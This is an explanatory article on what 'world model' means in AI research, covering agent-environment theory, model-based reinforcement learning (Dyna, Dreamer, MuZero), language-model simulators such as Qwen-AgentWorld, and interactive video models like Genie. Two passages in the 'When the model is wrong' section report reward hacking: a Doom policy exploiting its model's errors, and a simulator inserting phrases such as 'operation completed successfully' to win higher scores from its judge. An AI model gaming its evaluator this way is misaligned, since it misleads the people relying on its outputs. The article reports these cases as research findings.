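# What "world model" means in AI research: generated environments and internal representations

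## Where does the term "world model" come from, and what are its main meanings?

In AI research, a world model is, loosely, something in a machine that stands in for an environment, such as a room, a road or a board game. Researchers agree on little beyond that. People who train agents and build simulators use the term for a system made to predict or generate an environment, as video, 3D scenery or lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, use it for a representation of the world that they find inside a network trained for another task, such as predicting the next word of a text.

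The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the field still has no universally accepted definition of "world model", and *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls this a fundamental obstacle to progress. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six different research objects now called world models.

### The agent and its environment

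Most of these meanings are easiest to understand by picturing an agent that acts in an environment it cannot fully see. The agent might be a robot or a program that plays a video game. The environment's state is a complete description of it at a given moment. The agent usually has no access to the state. It receives an observation, which is a partial view such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats.

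The mathematical name for this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the environment got there. As Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets it out, two probability distributions do most of the work:

- The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
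- The observation function, O(o | s), gives the probability that the agent receives observation o when the environment is in state s.

A full POMDP also has a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on everything it has seen and done.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. The state is the number of the cell the agent is in. Moving right takes it from cell s to cell s + 1, and moving left takes it from s to s − 1, unless a wall blocks the move, in which case it stays in place. The result of each move is certain, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, P(4 | 3, right) might be 0.9 and P(3 | 3, right) might be 0.1.

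Now suppose the agent's only sensor reports whether there is a wall directly beside it, and on which side. The sensor reads "wall on the left" in cell 1, "wall on the right" in cell 5, and "no wall" in cells 2, 3 and 4. The agent starts in an unknown cell and the sensor reads "no wall", so it is in cell 2, 3 or 4. It moves right and the sensor reads "no wall" again. It cannot have started in cell 4, so it must now be in cell 3 or 4. It moves right once more and gets a third "no wall" reading, so it must now be in cell 4.

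All three readings were identical, so the agent could work out its position only by combining them with knowledge of how moves change the state. The running estimate it carries from step to step is its belief. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats this as central. On its account, a world model lets an agent infer the current state and imagine what could happen next.

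To imagine what comes next, an agent needs action-conditioned prediction, which means predicting what will follow if it takes a given action. For example, it should predict that moving right from cell 4 will produce the reading "wall on the right". In a rollout, the agent makes several such predictions in a row, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. If it starts from cell 2 and imagines three moves right, it predicts cell 3, then 4, then 5. An agent that can do this reliably can compare plans before acting.

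### From Craik's small-scale models to video generators

The idea of trying things out on an internal model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) wrote that reasoning has three stages. An engineer, for example, translates a bridge into numbers, calculates other numbers from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik suggested that the nervous system does the same with patterns of neural excitation. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can test alternatives in its head, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

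Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds oscillations of different frequencies. It looks nothing like the sea, but its output follows the rise and fall of the water at a given place. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it models.

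Both of today's camps can cite him as a predecessor. His examples were machines that people had built to predict something, but his hypothesis was about a model in the brain that scientists would have to look for.

Early AI programs used models that people wrote by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s system that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model".

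Around 1990 several researchers had neural networks learn the model instead. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, converted to numbers, passes through layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. To train the network, a program runs it on examples, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce that error.

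Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, paired two neural networks. The control network chose actions, and the "model network" learned to predict the controller's future inputs, including "pain" signals that were supposed to stay at zero. Because the model network was differentiable, the training program could trace predicted pain back through it to the actions responsible. Schmidhuber presented this as an extension of earlier work by Werbos, Jordan, Munro and others, so the idea has no single inventor.

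The phrase appears in the title of a paper from the same period, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, by Thrun, Moller and Linden. They trained a network to predict the next state and the reward from an action, then linked copies of it in a chain to look several steps ahead. In their simulation, a robot arm had to reach a rolling ball. An arm that only minimised its distance to the ball at each step trailed behind it, but with four steps of look-ahead the arm found the short cut. The researchers then changed the goal so that the arm had to approach the ball from above, and they did not have to retrain either of their networks. A separate model is appealing in large part because what the system has learned about the environment still applies when the goal changes.

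The term became popular much later, with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They described their work as a distillation of ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015, and the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) credits them with reviving the name. Their system learned to predict how a video game would unfold well enough for them to train an agent inside the predicted game, or "dream."

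Its first network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a second network predicted the next vector rather than the next frame's pixels. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space. In a car-racing game, 32 numbers represented a whole frame. The corridor example shows why such compression can work. A photograph taken from one of the cells might contain a million pixels, but a single number from 1 to 5 holds everything needed to predict moves. A component trained to predict the next abstract state, usually given an action, is called a latent dynamics model.

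Researchers studying language models also began using the term around 2021, with a different meaning. A language model learns by next-token prediction, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. This procedure does not specify a world, a state or an action.

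Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether such a network nevertheless keeps track of the situation that a text describes. One of their example texts describes a room with a key in a chest and continues, "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty. No sentence mentions this, but it limits what can sensibly come next. To test for such knowledge, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts facts about the situation from the language model's activations.

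A probe of the language model T5's internal representations, tested on text from simple adventure games, got every fact about an object (or pair of objects) right 96.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. It got every fact about a whole situation right 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the baseline. The researchers called the representations approximate and error-prone, but argued that they do most of what linguists expect of "world models in formal semantics".

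A year later, in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave a general description of world models for this line of work: "understandable models of the process producing the sequences". They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found the positions of the discs in its activations.

Researchers have also extended the label to models that generate video. In February 2024, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* introduced Sora, which generated up to a minute of video from text, and described scaling such models as a promising path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world". Yu and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the supply of data, since video is plentiful while recordings that include actions and rewards are scarce. Once some video models accepted actions as input, it was natural to use them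 as substitute environments for training and testing agents.

In *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) rejects this extension of the term, arguing that Sora is not a world model because a finished video cannot respond to a different action. In POMDP terms, Sora produces a plausible series of observations but does not take actions as input. That is a serious defect for planning but hardly matters for producing footage.

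### Models that people build and models that people find

The main contrast among these variants is between world models that people build to predict or generate an environment and those they find inside networks trained for other tasks. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain that in agent training, the designers decide where the model sits and how it learns, so "there is no mystery involved", whereas interpretability researchers have to determine whether a network contains a model at all.

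The corridor example can illustrate both kinds of world model. For one kind, a builder trains a network to predict the next cell from the current cell and a move. The network is the world model, so the only open question is how accurate it is.

Someone else writes out long logs of readings and moves ("no wall, right, no wall, right, wall on the right") and trains a network to predict the next token. The correct next token often depends on which cell the agent is in, so a network that tracked the cell would make fewer errors. But good predictions alone do not prove that the network does this. It may have learned a set of separate rules, such as "after four moves right in a row, answer 'wall on the right'", which happens to be correct from any starting cell. Quanta Magazine reports the view that today's language models mostly learn such "bags of heuristics".

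To find out, a researcher has to examine the model's activations. One tool is the linear probe, a linear function trained to estimate a property, here the cell number, from the activations. Another is the causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations to encode cell 2 instead of cell 4 and checks whether the predictions change to match. If both succeed, that is good evidence for an internal world model.

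| Kind of world model | What it produces | Its version in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Generative world model | Video frames or 3D scenes | A picture of the view from the next cell |
| Latent dynamics model | The next abstract state, as a vector | A few numbers that stand for the next cell |
| Internal world model | No output of its own; it is part of a network that outputs something else | The current cell, readable from the activations of a network that predicts log entries |

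The two camps also require different things of a world model. An agent that plans needs one that predicts the effects of its actions, such as moving left. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of an internal world model requires only a representation of the current state, so a network could qualify by encoding "cell 4" without representing what a move left would do. They add in a footnote that Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system, though named and designed as a world model, need not contain one in their sense. They would have to examine its network, like any other, to find out whether it does.

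Video and 3D models are clearly on the built side. Chatellier's examples are Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which generates game-like video in response to a player's actions, and World Labs' Marble, which turns a text prompt or photograph into a 3D environment that the user can edit and download. Neither has to be part of an agent, since a person can be the only user.

Latent prediction is harder to classify. It covers latent dynamics models like the one from 2018 and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design associated with the researcher Yann LeCun. JEPA predicts the representation of missing or future input instead of its pixels. In LeCun's proposal, the world model estimates what perception leaves out about the state of the world and predicts plausible future states, as the agent in the corridor had to do.

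Engineers build such a component on purpose, choosing its parts and training target, and they can point to it in a diagram. But it works inside the agent, and its output is a vector that a person can't interpret by reading it. The engineers may set the vector's length at 32 numbers, but training determines what each number represents. Finding out whether those numbers encode the car's position on the track requires training a probe, as with a language model.

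## What is a world model in agent training?

In agent training, a world model is a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and its purpose is to help the agent act better. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. An agent can learn this way from real experience alone, but it often needs a lot of it, which is a much bigger problem for a robot that can break things than for an agent in a video game.

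Model-based reinforcement learning adds a model and runs in a cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and a program records each observation, action and reward.
2. The program fits a model to the records. According to the survey *World Models*, researchers in this area often define a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function T̂(s′ | s, a) together with a reward predictor R̂(r | s, a).
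3. The agent uses the model. It can plan, by rolling out several sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one, or it can train its policy on rollouts as if they were real experience.
4. The agent goes back to the real environment with its improved policy and collects new records, which help to correct the model.

Planning makes every decision slower. Training on rollouts moves the computation to an earlier stage and leaves a policy that can act at once.

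### From Dyna to training inside a dream

Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in 1991, is the classic early system that trained on its own predictions. In its simplest form, the model is a table that lists the reward and next state that followed each action the agent has tried in each state.

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor can see which cell it is in and gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5. It wanders until it steps from cell 4 to cell 5. A simple learner without a model then raises only its estimate for moving right in cell 4. To learn that moving right in cell 3 is also good, it has to walk there again. Between real moves, Dyna picks random entries from its table and applies the same learning rule to them as if they had just happened. This raises the estimate for cell 3, and then the one for cell 2, without the agent taking a step.

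Imagined updates can greatly reduce the number of real runs an agent needs. In a maze that Sutton and Andrew Barto use in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with no imagined updates needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With 5 imagined updates per real step, it needed about 5 runs, and with 50, about 3.

A table is useless for camera images, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system used neural networks instead. It had three parts, which they trained one after another, starting from recordings of random play:

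- The vision model, V, produces the latent vector for each frame, z. Training pushes it to keep enough information to reconstruct the frame.
- The memory model, M, carries a vector of numbers, h, from step to step as a running summary of the past. From the action, z and h it predicts a probability distribution over the next z. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, since the game can often go more than one way.
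- The controller, C, chooses the action. It is a single layer, small enough for an evolutionary algorithm to train by trying many versions of its weights and moving towards those that score best.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, only the controller (C) has access to the reward. The vision model (V) learns what the game looks like and the memory model (M) learns how it changes, both without information about which parts of the game matter for the reward.

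Their two experiments used the model differently. In the car-racing game, C trained on the real track, and M only supplied h as an extra input. The controller averaged 632 points with z alone and 906 with both z and h. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 over 100 consecutive trials, and *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the companion paper, claims the first known solution. In the other experiment, which used a version of the shooter Doom where the player dodges fireballs, C trained entirely inside M's predictions. It then played the real game successfully with no further training. The racing result supports the claim that learning to predict yields useful features, but only the Doom result shows that rollouts can replace the real game for training.

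### The Dreamer agents

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this three-part design as the pattern that later methods adapt. The best known of these methods are the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020. Dreamer merges vision and memory into one network, the recurrent state-space model, and trains its parts together.

The model's state at time t has two parts. One, hₜ, is a deterministic memory that the network computes from the previous state and action. The other, zₜ, is random, and the network has two ways to produce it:

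- The posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), uses the memory and the current observation, xₜ.
- The prior, p(zₜ | hₜ), uses the memory alone.

Suppose an agent in cell 4 of a slippery corridor tries to move right, and the move works nine times out of ten. Before the sensor reading arrives, a good prior gives cell 5 a probability of 0.9 and cell 4 a probability of 0.1. The sensor then reads "wall on the right", and the posterior gives cell 5 a probability of 1. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that training uses both distributions, but imagination uses only the prior because an imagined step has no observation.

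The loss, which is the error that training reduces, has three terms:

- The prediction term penalises errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues.
- The dynamics term pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict what it would have inferred from the observation.
- The representation term pulls the posterior towards the prior, which favours latent states that are easy to predict. It has a smaller weight, since an encoder could make prediction trivially easy by encoding nothing.

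The last two terms both measure the gap between posterior and prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the corridor example, this divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the model gave cells 4 and 5 equal chances, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

Dreamer then trains a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates the value of a state: the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Each rollout starts from a latent state that the model inferred from real experience. The actor picks an action, the prior predicts the next latent state, and a small network predicts the reward. These steps repeat without the model needing to generate images.

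*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for this training, the λ-return:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The number λ, often 0.95, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. Suppose the agent imagines moving right from cell 3 to cell 4 and then to cell 5, where it earns 1 and the episode ends. Without the discount, the return from cell 4 is 1. If the critic values cell 4 at 0.6, the return from cell 3 is 0 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.98. If the critic valued cell 3 at 0.5, the move turned out better than expected, so training makes it more likely.

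The third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed group of settings. Much of that came from stabilising techniques, such as compressing rewards and values logarithmically so that the same settings work for games with scores in the thousands and games with scores of 0 or 1. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it did this only occasionally and suggests that its recurrent memory may be too short-lived. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the original memory design with two replacements, one built on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the other on a structured state-space model.

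### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 3 learned Minecraft by playing it for about 1,400 hours. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 the harder task of learning from a fixed set of recordings, without playing the game during training. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and is much closer to a video generator than its predecessors were. A tokenizer compresses each frame, and a transformer predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The transformer starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Similar systems typically take 64 or more steps, but Dreamer 4 was trained to take larger steps with little loss of accuracy, so it needs only four and runs at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor.

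Training has three phases. The model first learns to predict 2,541 hours of recorded play. The researchers then add outputs for actions and rewards, so that it learns to imitate human players on named tasks and to recognise success. Finally, they freeze the transformer and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the transformer's rollouts.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found a diamond in 0.7% of games. An agent built on Google's pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time and never found a diamond. OpenAI's earlier offline agent, which had 100 times as much data, usually got no further than making sticks. Dreamer 4's own policy before the third phase is the most relevant comparison for world models, because both versions had the same model and data.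 Imagination training made the agent faster and more successful, and it helped most with the hardest items.

Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a first, but it is far from mastery. The researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks to follow during the test.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside Dreamer 4's world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. They left out Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which might also be used to train agents, because it accepts only camera movements and a single "interact" button. They call their model "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers just 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

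In another experiment, they trained the model on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of how well the model predicts the effects of actions, it got 85% of the benefit of having every action recorded, and on another it got the full benefit. If this holds outside Minecraft, most of the training data for such models could be ordinary video.

There does not seem to be a Dreamer 5. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a small team backed by the company Reactor released an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 in July 2026. Hafner now runs Embo, a robotics company, according to his website.

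### MuZero and what a model can leave out

Dreamer 3 has to reconstruct its observations, so it uses capacity on whatever fills the screen. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) warns that this can draw an agent towards visually rich details that are irrelevant to the task. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, does not reconstruct observations.

MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and a new latent state. The third takes a latent state and returns a value and a set of promising actions. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures, applying these functions at each branch. In training, it follows a recorded sequence of actions for several steps, and the loss compares its predicted rewards, values and action preferences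 with better estimates from the actual game and from the search. The loss does not require the latent state to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero was given the rules to use in its search and MuZero had to learn a substitute for them.

Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver (2020) gave a formal account of why this can work, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The one-step update for state s is

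(Tπv)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for some collection of policies and functions, if it gives the same result as the environment for every pair of them. If the collection includes every policy and every function, the model has to get all the transition probabilities right. The smaller the collection, the more models qualify, and many of them are wrong about the world in ways that make no difference to those updates.

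Some of what value-equivalent models leave out is harmless. If a lamp in the corridor flickers at random, a model that reconstructs images has to represent the lamp, while a value-equivalent model can ignore it. But a value-equivalent model can also discard real structure. If a red corridor and a blue corridor have the same layout and the same reward at the right-hand end, the model can treat red cell 3 and blue cell 3 as one state, which doesn't show which corridor the agent is in.

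It can also predict states that do not exist. On the slippery floor, moving right from cell 3 takes the agent to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in cell 3. If cell 4 is worth 0.9 and cell 3 is worth 0.8, the expected value is 0.89. A model can get this value right by predicting, with certainty, a single state worth 0.89, even though no cell in the corridor has that value.

This gives up part of the advantage of Thrun and colleagues' robot arm, whose model still worked when the goal changed. If the reward moves to the red corridor only, an agent whose model has merged the two corridors cannot plan for the change. The latent state is also hard to interpret because MuZero has no decoder to turn it back into an image, so researchers need a probe to find out what it represents.

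### Language models as simulators

Many agents now work in text environments, such as a command line, a website or a collection of software tools. For these agents, a world model can be a language model that predicts what the environment will return. The largest project of this kind is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in June 2026. Given a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, the model writes the next observation. It covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software engineering and Android phones, and represents screens as structured text instead of pixels.

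Predicting an environment's response can take a lot of reasoning. In one example, the model must predict what a terminal prints when a command fetches data from a local server and passes it to a parser. The model infers that the server never started because Node.js is not installed. It then predicts that the fetch will fail silently and that the parser, receiving no input, will raise a particular error.

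The team trained the model in three stages. It first learned from recorded interactions and from specialist text on subjects such as law and medicine. The team excluded from the loss most tokens in uninformative replies, such as a tool echoing its input. The model then learned from about 7,000 examples to reason explicitly before predicting. Finally, the team trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward came mainly from another language model, which scored the predictions against a rubric, and partly from programs that checked whether they were exactly correct.

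To measure fidelity, the team compared 2,170 predictions with what the real environments had returned. GPT-5.2, a language model, scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the team converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Average score | Web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | 58.71 | 37.82 |
| The same model before this training | 54.74 | 30.81 |
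| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 37.26 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, smaller version | 56.39 | 36.69 |
| The same model before this training | 47.73 | 25.98 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is under half a point on a benchmark the Qwen Team built itself, so it does not mean much. The gains from training are more convincing, especially for the smaller model. Search is the weakest area for every model the team tested, which makes sense because predicting a page of search results requires knowing what is on the web.

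The team then used the simulator to train a smaller Qwen agent in 4,000 environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that was not in the simulator's training data. The agent's scores on two benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second did not rise.

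Language models can also support planning. WebDreamer, a system for web agents, predicts the results of several candidate actions before taking one. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reimplements a version in which the agent proposes three actions and the model simulates each one three times, step by step. A language model then rates each simulation ten times, each time as a success, on the right track, or neither, and the agent takes the action with the best average rating.

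### When the model is wrong

Every learned model makes mistakes, and rollouts magnify them because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a 15-step rollout is entirely correct 86% of the time and a 100-step rollout only 37% of the time. In practice it can be worse, because after one mistake the model has to predict from a situation unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Hafner and colleagues saw this in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Once a player had placed a few blocks, the model filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built.

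A policy trained inside the model can also learn to exploit the model's errors, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well there, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber observed this in the video game Doom, in an experiment that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells. In some rollouts, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. When the researchers made the model's predictions nearly deterministic, the policy survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, no better than acting at random. They then made the predictions more random, so that the model was harder to exploit. At a well-chosen level of randomness, survival fell to about 900 time steps in the model and rose to about 1,100 in the real game.

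*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) randomly switches off parts of the predictive network, so that the controller practises in many slightly different dreams and cannot rely on the flaws of any single one.

Another common remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a state the agent actually visited. Michael Janner and colleagues did this in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) and also trained several models on the same data. Where such models disagree, they probably had little data to learn from, and later methods subtract a penalty from the reward there. A short rollout misses distant rewards, but a critic can estimate the rewards that would follow after it ends.

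Dreamer 4 has several protections. It adds a little noise to past frames so that the model learns to tolerate small flaws in its own output, and it penalises the policy for straying far from the human players' behaviour. In the later training phases, half of the clips are selected to show a player succeeding at a task. A model that learned dynamics from these would predict success too often, so Dreamer 4 learns to predict future frames only from the unselected half.

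Language simulators have a similar problem. When an agent practised using software tools in Qwen-AgentWorld without detailed instructions about the hidden state of the environment, its score on one benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5. With those instructions and deliberate obstacles such as intermittent errors, it rose to 36.1. During training, the simulator also learned to get higher scores from its judge by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions. The team countered this with exact checks and stricter scoring.

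### How this community tests a world model

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. The survey takes the second view and defines a model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. The usual experiment compares agents with and without the model in the real environment. This catches failures that a prediction score would miss, such as the controller that did well in its model's simulation of Doom but failed in the actual game.

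A drawback of the test is that its result depends on everything else the agent has. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* states its main finding in its title. An agent that already has instructions for the task has less need to predict what each click will do, however accurate the world model is.

Inaccuracy can also make a world model more useful for training. The Qwen Team trained one search agent on a live search engine and another in a fictional world, where every fact was invented and the simulator deliberately withheld full answers from its search snippets. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional world reached 50.3% on a test of real web research, compared with 45.6% for the agent trained on the live engine. The live engine's snippets often contained enough information, so its agent learned not to open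 the pages. The other agent had to open them, and this habit helped it on the real web.

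## What do video and 3D world models generate?

Generative world models produce an environment that people can look at and often move through. Some generate video one frame at a time. Others build a 3D scene and save it as a file that graphics software can display. A generated world has to look right to people, whereas an agent's world model can be useful even if its predictions mean nothing to a human viewer. Many developers also claim that their generated worlds behave correctly, which is much harder to check.

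Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Masks to Worlds* that a "true" world model needs a memory that keeps the world coherent over time, as well as a generator and a loop that takes in actions.

### How an interactive video model works

An interactive video model repeats one cycle many times a second:

1. An encoder compresses the latest frame. At a resolution of 720p, a frame has 1280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers, so predicting it directly would be very slow.
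2. A second network, usually a transformer, takes the compressed past frames and the user's actions and predicts the next compressed frame. Most current systems do this by diffusion, the stepwise removal of noise that Dreamer 4 also uses.
3. A decoder turns the prediction back into pixels for the screen.
4. The program adds the new frame to the history, reads the user's next action and starts again.

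In symbols, the model draws the next frame from

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ),

where x is a frame, a is an action and k is the number of earlier frames that the model can still use. At 24 frames per second, the whole cycle has to finish in about 42 milliseconds. A generator that makes a finished clip can work on the first and last frames together and adjust each to fit the other. An interactive model cannot, because the user has not yet chosen the later actions.

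The formula contains no state, so the history has to serve as the belief, which causes problems when the history is too short. In the five-cell corridor, a user who starts at the left-hand wall and takes two steps right is in cell 3. The frames and actions are enough to show this as long as the history still includes the frame with the wall. Once that frame drops out, the remaining view fits cells 2, 3 and 4. The model might then put the right-hand wall one or three steps away, and either would look plausible.

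A longer history takes more computation. World Labs, the company behind Marble, estimates that applying current video architectures directly to 4K video at 60 frames per second would require generating over 100,000 tokens per second, or over six million for one minute of play.

Smaller models can reach interactive speeds more easily. Microsoft Research's WHAMM generates more than 10 frames per second in response to game controller input. Overworld (2026) claims that its Waypoint-1.5 generates up to 60 frames per second at 720p on consumer hardware, but this figure comes from a press release that gives little information about how long a scene stays consistent.

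### How the first Genie inferred actions

Online video rarely shows which buttons somebody pressed, so a model cannot learn the effects of actions from it directly. In *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024), Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind overcame this problem with a system trained on about 30,000 hours of video from 2D platform games, with no record of the players' actions.

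During training, one network receives the past frames and the next frame, and passes one of only eight possible codes to a second network. The second network has to reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and the code. It can already get the scenery from the past frames, so the code is most useful if it carries what can't be predicted from those frames. In a platform game, that is mostly the player's action.

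The same applies to a silent video of someone walking in the corridor, where the view from cell 3 could lead to the view from cell 2, 3 or 4. A code that distinguishes these cases reduces the reconstruction error, so training tends to produce codes for "left", "stay" and "right". The codes have no labels, so a user has to try each one to find out what it does. The method can also wrongly learn codes for changes that no player controls. For example, if a lamp in the corridor flickers unpredictably, a code that records the lamp also reduces the error.

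After training, the researchers discarded the network that took the next frame as input. A user now supplied the code, and the system generated the next frame.

The researchers also used the inferred actions to train agents. They labeled video of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game, with these actions and trained a policy to imitate them. They then needed only 200 examples with real button presses to translate the inferred actions into CoinRun's controls. The policy scored as well as one trained entirely on the true actions. The first Genie was barely usable as an environment, though, because it generated about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames.

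### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Later versions of Genie moved to 3D views and more conventional controls. *Game Worlds on Tap* describes Genie 2 as doing the work of both a graphics engine and a physics engine, since it uses earlier frames and keyboard input to predict what the player sees. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the first version that ran in real time. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced its successor on 27 October 2026, and Google opened it to some paying subscribers three weeks later.

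| System | Picture | Length of consistency | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (2024) | 160 × 90 pixels, about 1 frame per second | 16 frames of memory | Eight inferred codes |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 360p, slower than real time | Usually 10–20 seconds | Keyboard and mouse |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p, 24 frames per second | A few minutes | Movement, and text prompts that change the scene |
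| Genie 4 (October 2026) | 720p, 24 frames per second, with sound | One or two minutes | Keyboard, and text prompts that change the scene |

Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* lists a resolution and frame rate for Genie 4 that match Genie 3's. Genie 4 improves on Genie 3 in realism, human movement, sound and the range of changes a user can make. Someone walking down a generated street can type an instruction to make it rain or add a character, and the scene changes without restarting. These text prompts are also actions, and a user can choose from far more of them than there are keys on a keyboard.

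Sources disagree about how long a Genie 4 world lasts. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* gives up to two minutes, "double its predecessor's limit". Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) gives about one minute of continuous use, citing the official model page. The doubling makes sense only if the predecessor's limit is the 60 seconds that Google originally allowed the public in Genie 3, because Parker-Holder and Fruchter had claimed a few minutes for that model. Google has now raised Genie 3's sessions to three minutes, and its *Genie 4 is now available* recommends Genie 3 for longer runs.

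Genie 4 also relies more on language models. iFeng's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) explains that Gemini plans the sequence of events and Genie 4 renders it, which the developers call a "hybrid world model". If a stove catches fire in a generated kitchen, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should start, then people should react. Video generators have trouble sustaining such chains of cause and effect. When Genie 4 gets one right, the success may be at least partly due to Gemini's planning, so it is weak evidence about what the video model itself has learned.

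Google lists intricate physical interactions and long-term permanence among the problems that remain unsolved even with this help. Mynavi News reports that objects can change position or appearance during long sessions or after many edits.

### Generated worlds for agents and cars

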